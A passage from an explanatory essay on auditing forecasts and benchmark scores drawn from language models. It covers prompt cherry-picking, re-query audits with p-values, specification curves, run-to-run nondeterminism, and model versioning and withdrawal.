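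A careful firm can avoid being caught if it runs the same audit privately and reports an answer just below the 95th percentile, which is about 0.36 in the example. Without an audit, the best of 100 framings would have given it 0.47. The result of an audit with 99 framings depends partly on luck, so an answer exactly at the 95th percentile still has a 44 per cent chance of being flagged. At 0.32, the chance is only 2.5 per cent. The audit therefore works best against a firm that reports the highest answer it can find and worst against one that stops searching early, which is the opposite of what Elliott and colleagues found for p-values.

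How much a careful firm can still gain without risking detection depends on the spread of the model's answers. If σ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the 95th percentile would be 0.23, so the firm could gain very little.

Auditing several forecasts makes it harder for a firm to stay just below the limit. Unlike raw forecasts, an honest firm's audit p-values have a known distribution, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so an auditor can combine them with Fisher's method. Three forecasts with p = 0.10 each give a combined p-value of 0.03, and ten give 0.0008. This assumes that the framings' effects on the forecasts are independent. If an honest firm used the same standard wording for all ten forecasts, and that wording happened to produce high answers, the combined test would count that one piece of luck ten times.

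A low p-value doesn't prove that the firm searched. Suppose 10 firms in 100 keep the best of 10 answers and the other 90 ask once. A large audit would flag about 4 of the 10 firms that searched and 4.5 of the 90 that didn't, so more than half of the flagged firms would be honest. A firm could also have a good reason for an unusual wording, such as removing an ambiguity.

Investors may not need to settle whether the firm searched, because the audit also gives them the median of 99 answers, which they can use instead of the firm's figure. In the example, that median should be between 0.18 and 0.22.

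In *One prompt is not enough*, Yevhen Kostiuk and Kenneth Enevoldsen do something close to a re-query audit, but of benchmark scores rather than forecasts. They had three language models write prompts for each of 11 tasks and kept about 40 per task after checking them by hand. They then compared the published scores of six embedding models with the scores from these prompts. Besides the high published scores mentioned earlier, they found some far below the median. The BGE models, for example, did much better on a tweet sentiment task with most of the new prompts than with the default one. A poor default prompt can therefore make a model look worse than it is, even if nobody selected the result.

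Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tested how much a developer could gain by choosing prompts. The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Someone who chose the prompts for every model could put any of the six first, including the one in last place. They warn that about 40 machine-written prompts per task is a small sample and may not reflect what people write. With 40 prompts, the lowest p-value an audit could give is 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent.

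### Publishing the whole spread

The firm could publish the answers to all the framings without waiting for an audit. Statisticians do something similar when they draw a specification curve. They run every reasonable analysis of a dataset and plot the results from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that shows which choices produced each result. Miao and colleagues drew one from 4,392 analyses that AI agents ran on the immigration question. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones, so a reader who checked one choice at a time would have missed how the agents reached their results.

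Crainic and colleagues apply the method to prompts for simulated survey respondents. Their grid has 2,592 combinations of choices across six models, and they used 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. They measured how much of the variation in the answers came from each choice. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16 per cent of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5 per cent. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. Committing to one model would therefore remove the largest source of variation on those two questions, but not on gun control.

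Some conclusions stayed the same under almost any prompt. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans kept its direction in 95, 95 and 83 per cent of cases on the three questions. In the tram example, 99.7 per cent of framings give a probability below 0.50, so the firm could safely report that, according to the model, an opening by the end of 2027 is unlikely. But agreement among prompts doesn't make an answer accurate. On the well-posed questions, the simulated partisan gaps were about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as those among real respondents.

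Crainic and colleagues propose a reporting standard for prompts. Publishing all 1,024 framings for the tram line would cost the firm about $7 in queries and show investors both the typical answer, 0.20, and the highest, 0.55.

The main objection is that someone has to choose the framings. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that researchers who compare prompts can find only the best one in a limited, arbitrary set that reflects their own intuitions. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* could compare its 252 configurations of simulated respondents with data from real people, but no such data exist for a tram line that hasn't opened.

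A firm can exploit this freedom by fixing five of the ten two-way choices in its own favour and varying the other five. This gives it 32 framings whose answers centre on 0.36, and its published curve would look thorough. An auditor can cheat in the opposite direction. If a rival of the firm fixed the same five choices unfavourably, an honest report of 0.20 would fail an audit with 99 framings about 80 per cent of the time.

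An impartial auditor could still misjudge which framings are reasonable. Suppose honest askers' framings have a σ of 0.5. If the framings on the auditor's list have a σ of only 0.3, a large audit will flag 16 per cent of honest reports instead of 5. If they have a σ of 0.7, the audit will catch only 10 per cent of the firms that keep the best of 10. The auditor should therefore publish the list before the audit. Because queries are cheap, a firm that objects to the list can pay for another audit with a different one, and readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of list.

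### When the same query gives a different answer

An audit is also harder to interpret if the model's answers vary between identical queries. Zhu and Zhang (2026) encountered this problem in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* when they tried to test whether a language model could tell from part of a worked arithmetic solution if the final answer would be right. The model first had to pass stability tests with thresholds fixed in advance, and it never did.

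In a small part of a study with 52,988 request attempts, Zhu and Zhang had a model rank ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests. At least 24 hours later, they sent the same requests again, byte for byte, with the temperature at 0. Only 78 of the 100 rankings were the same, short of the required 99%. Every request had gone through, and all the information the provider returned about the model was unchanged.

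They first blamed overnight changes, but a follow-up ruled this out for the days they tested. Median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days. A second round over five more days gave 0.815 and 0.810. Switching providers didn't help, as median same-day agreement at the four providers they tested ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

One known cause of such variation is that providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the model's calculations. Zhu and Zhang couldn't tell from outside whether this explained their results. They also ran an open model on their own server with software designed to prevent the problem. Among well-formed replies, agreement was 0.987 when the server was quiet and 0.893 when it was handling eight other streams of requests.

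Their ranking task was especially hard because swapping any two neighbours among the ten candidates counted as a complete failure. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by only one such swap. The top candidate was the same in 95 of the 100 pairs of rankings, and 98.6 per cent of the comparisons between two candidates came out the same way.

The candidates were also often nearly tied. In an earlier part of the project, Zhu and Zhang measured the model's probability that each of four solutions was correct. The smallest gap between neighbouring solutions was typically 0.0000000003. When they repeated a measurement, the probability typically moved by 0.007, which is enough to reorder the solutions.

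A forecast is more like those probabilities than like the rankings. A change of 0.007 would hardly matter to investors, but 5 per cent of the repeated measurements changed by 0.08 or more. Zhu and Zhang calculated their probabilities from the model's scores for two answer labels, and a percentage that a model writes out as text could vary more.

Random variation doesn't invalidate a re-query audit, because it affects the firm's answer and the auditor's answers alike. But the auditor has to use the same number of runs per answer as the firm did. If the firm reported a single run and the auditor averaged five for each framing, the auditor's answers would vary less and the audit would flag too many honest firms. Zhu and Zhang recommend averaging several runs as part of the measurement from the start. In their simulation, two separate rankings that each combined five runs matched exactly 98 per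 cent of the time.

The variation is a bigger problem when a reader reruns a single query to check whether the firm invented its answer. If the firm reports 70 per cent and the rerun returns 66, the difference doesn't show whether the firm invented its figure. A signature from the provider would be better evidence.

Honest firms can also fail an audit if the provider has changed the model since their query. If the typical answer had fallen from 0.20 to 0.12, for example, a third of honest firms would fail a large audit. The details that providers return with an answer may not reveal such a change. Some include a "fingerprint" meant to identify the system that produced the answer, but two of the four providers in Zhu and Zhang's test returned none. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day's test, and answers with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than others. The auditor therefore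 needs separate proof of which model ran.

### Withdrawn models, private documents and convenient questions

An audit is impossible if the model is no longer available. Zhu and Zhang note that undated model names are only pointers to particular versions, and that one provider retired its undated names in mid-2026. A firm that expected an audit could choose a model that the provider was about to withdraw. Investors could run the audit as soon as the forecast appears, or ignore forecasts from models that won't remain available until the tram line's planned opening date. Published weights would avoid the problem, as long as somebody keeps a copy and has the hardware to run it.

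Investors also can't repeat the firm's query if it included a confidential schedule. The firm could show the schedule to an auditor who agrees to keep it secret. Or the provider could combine the auditor's framings with the documents in the firm's stored query and return only the answers.

An audit also can't detect one-sided evidence. If the firm attached only the two favourable documents from the earlier example, a coherent predictor would return 75 per cent for every framing. All m answers would match the firm's, so p would be 1, the best possible result for the firm. The auditor can learn a little more by asking the question without any documents. The answer would be 50 per cent, which shows that the attachments added 25 points and that investors should ask what else the firm has on file.

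The audit also helps little when the firm has picked the most favourable of several committed models. An auditor could put the same query to all of them and rank the answers, but with five models the lowest possible p-value is 1/5, and reaching 0.05 would take at least 20.

Finally, an audit doesn't test the firm's choice of question. If the firm asked about one section of the line, every faithful rewording will also be about that section. Investors who care about the whole route can ask about it for another 0.7 cents.
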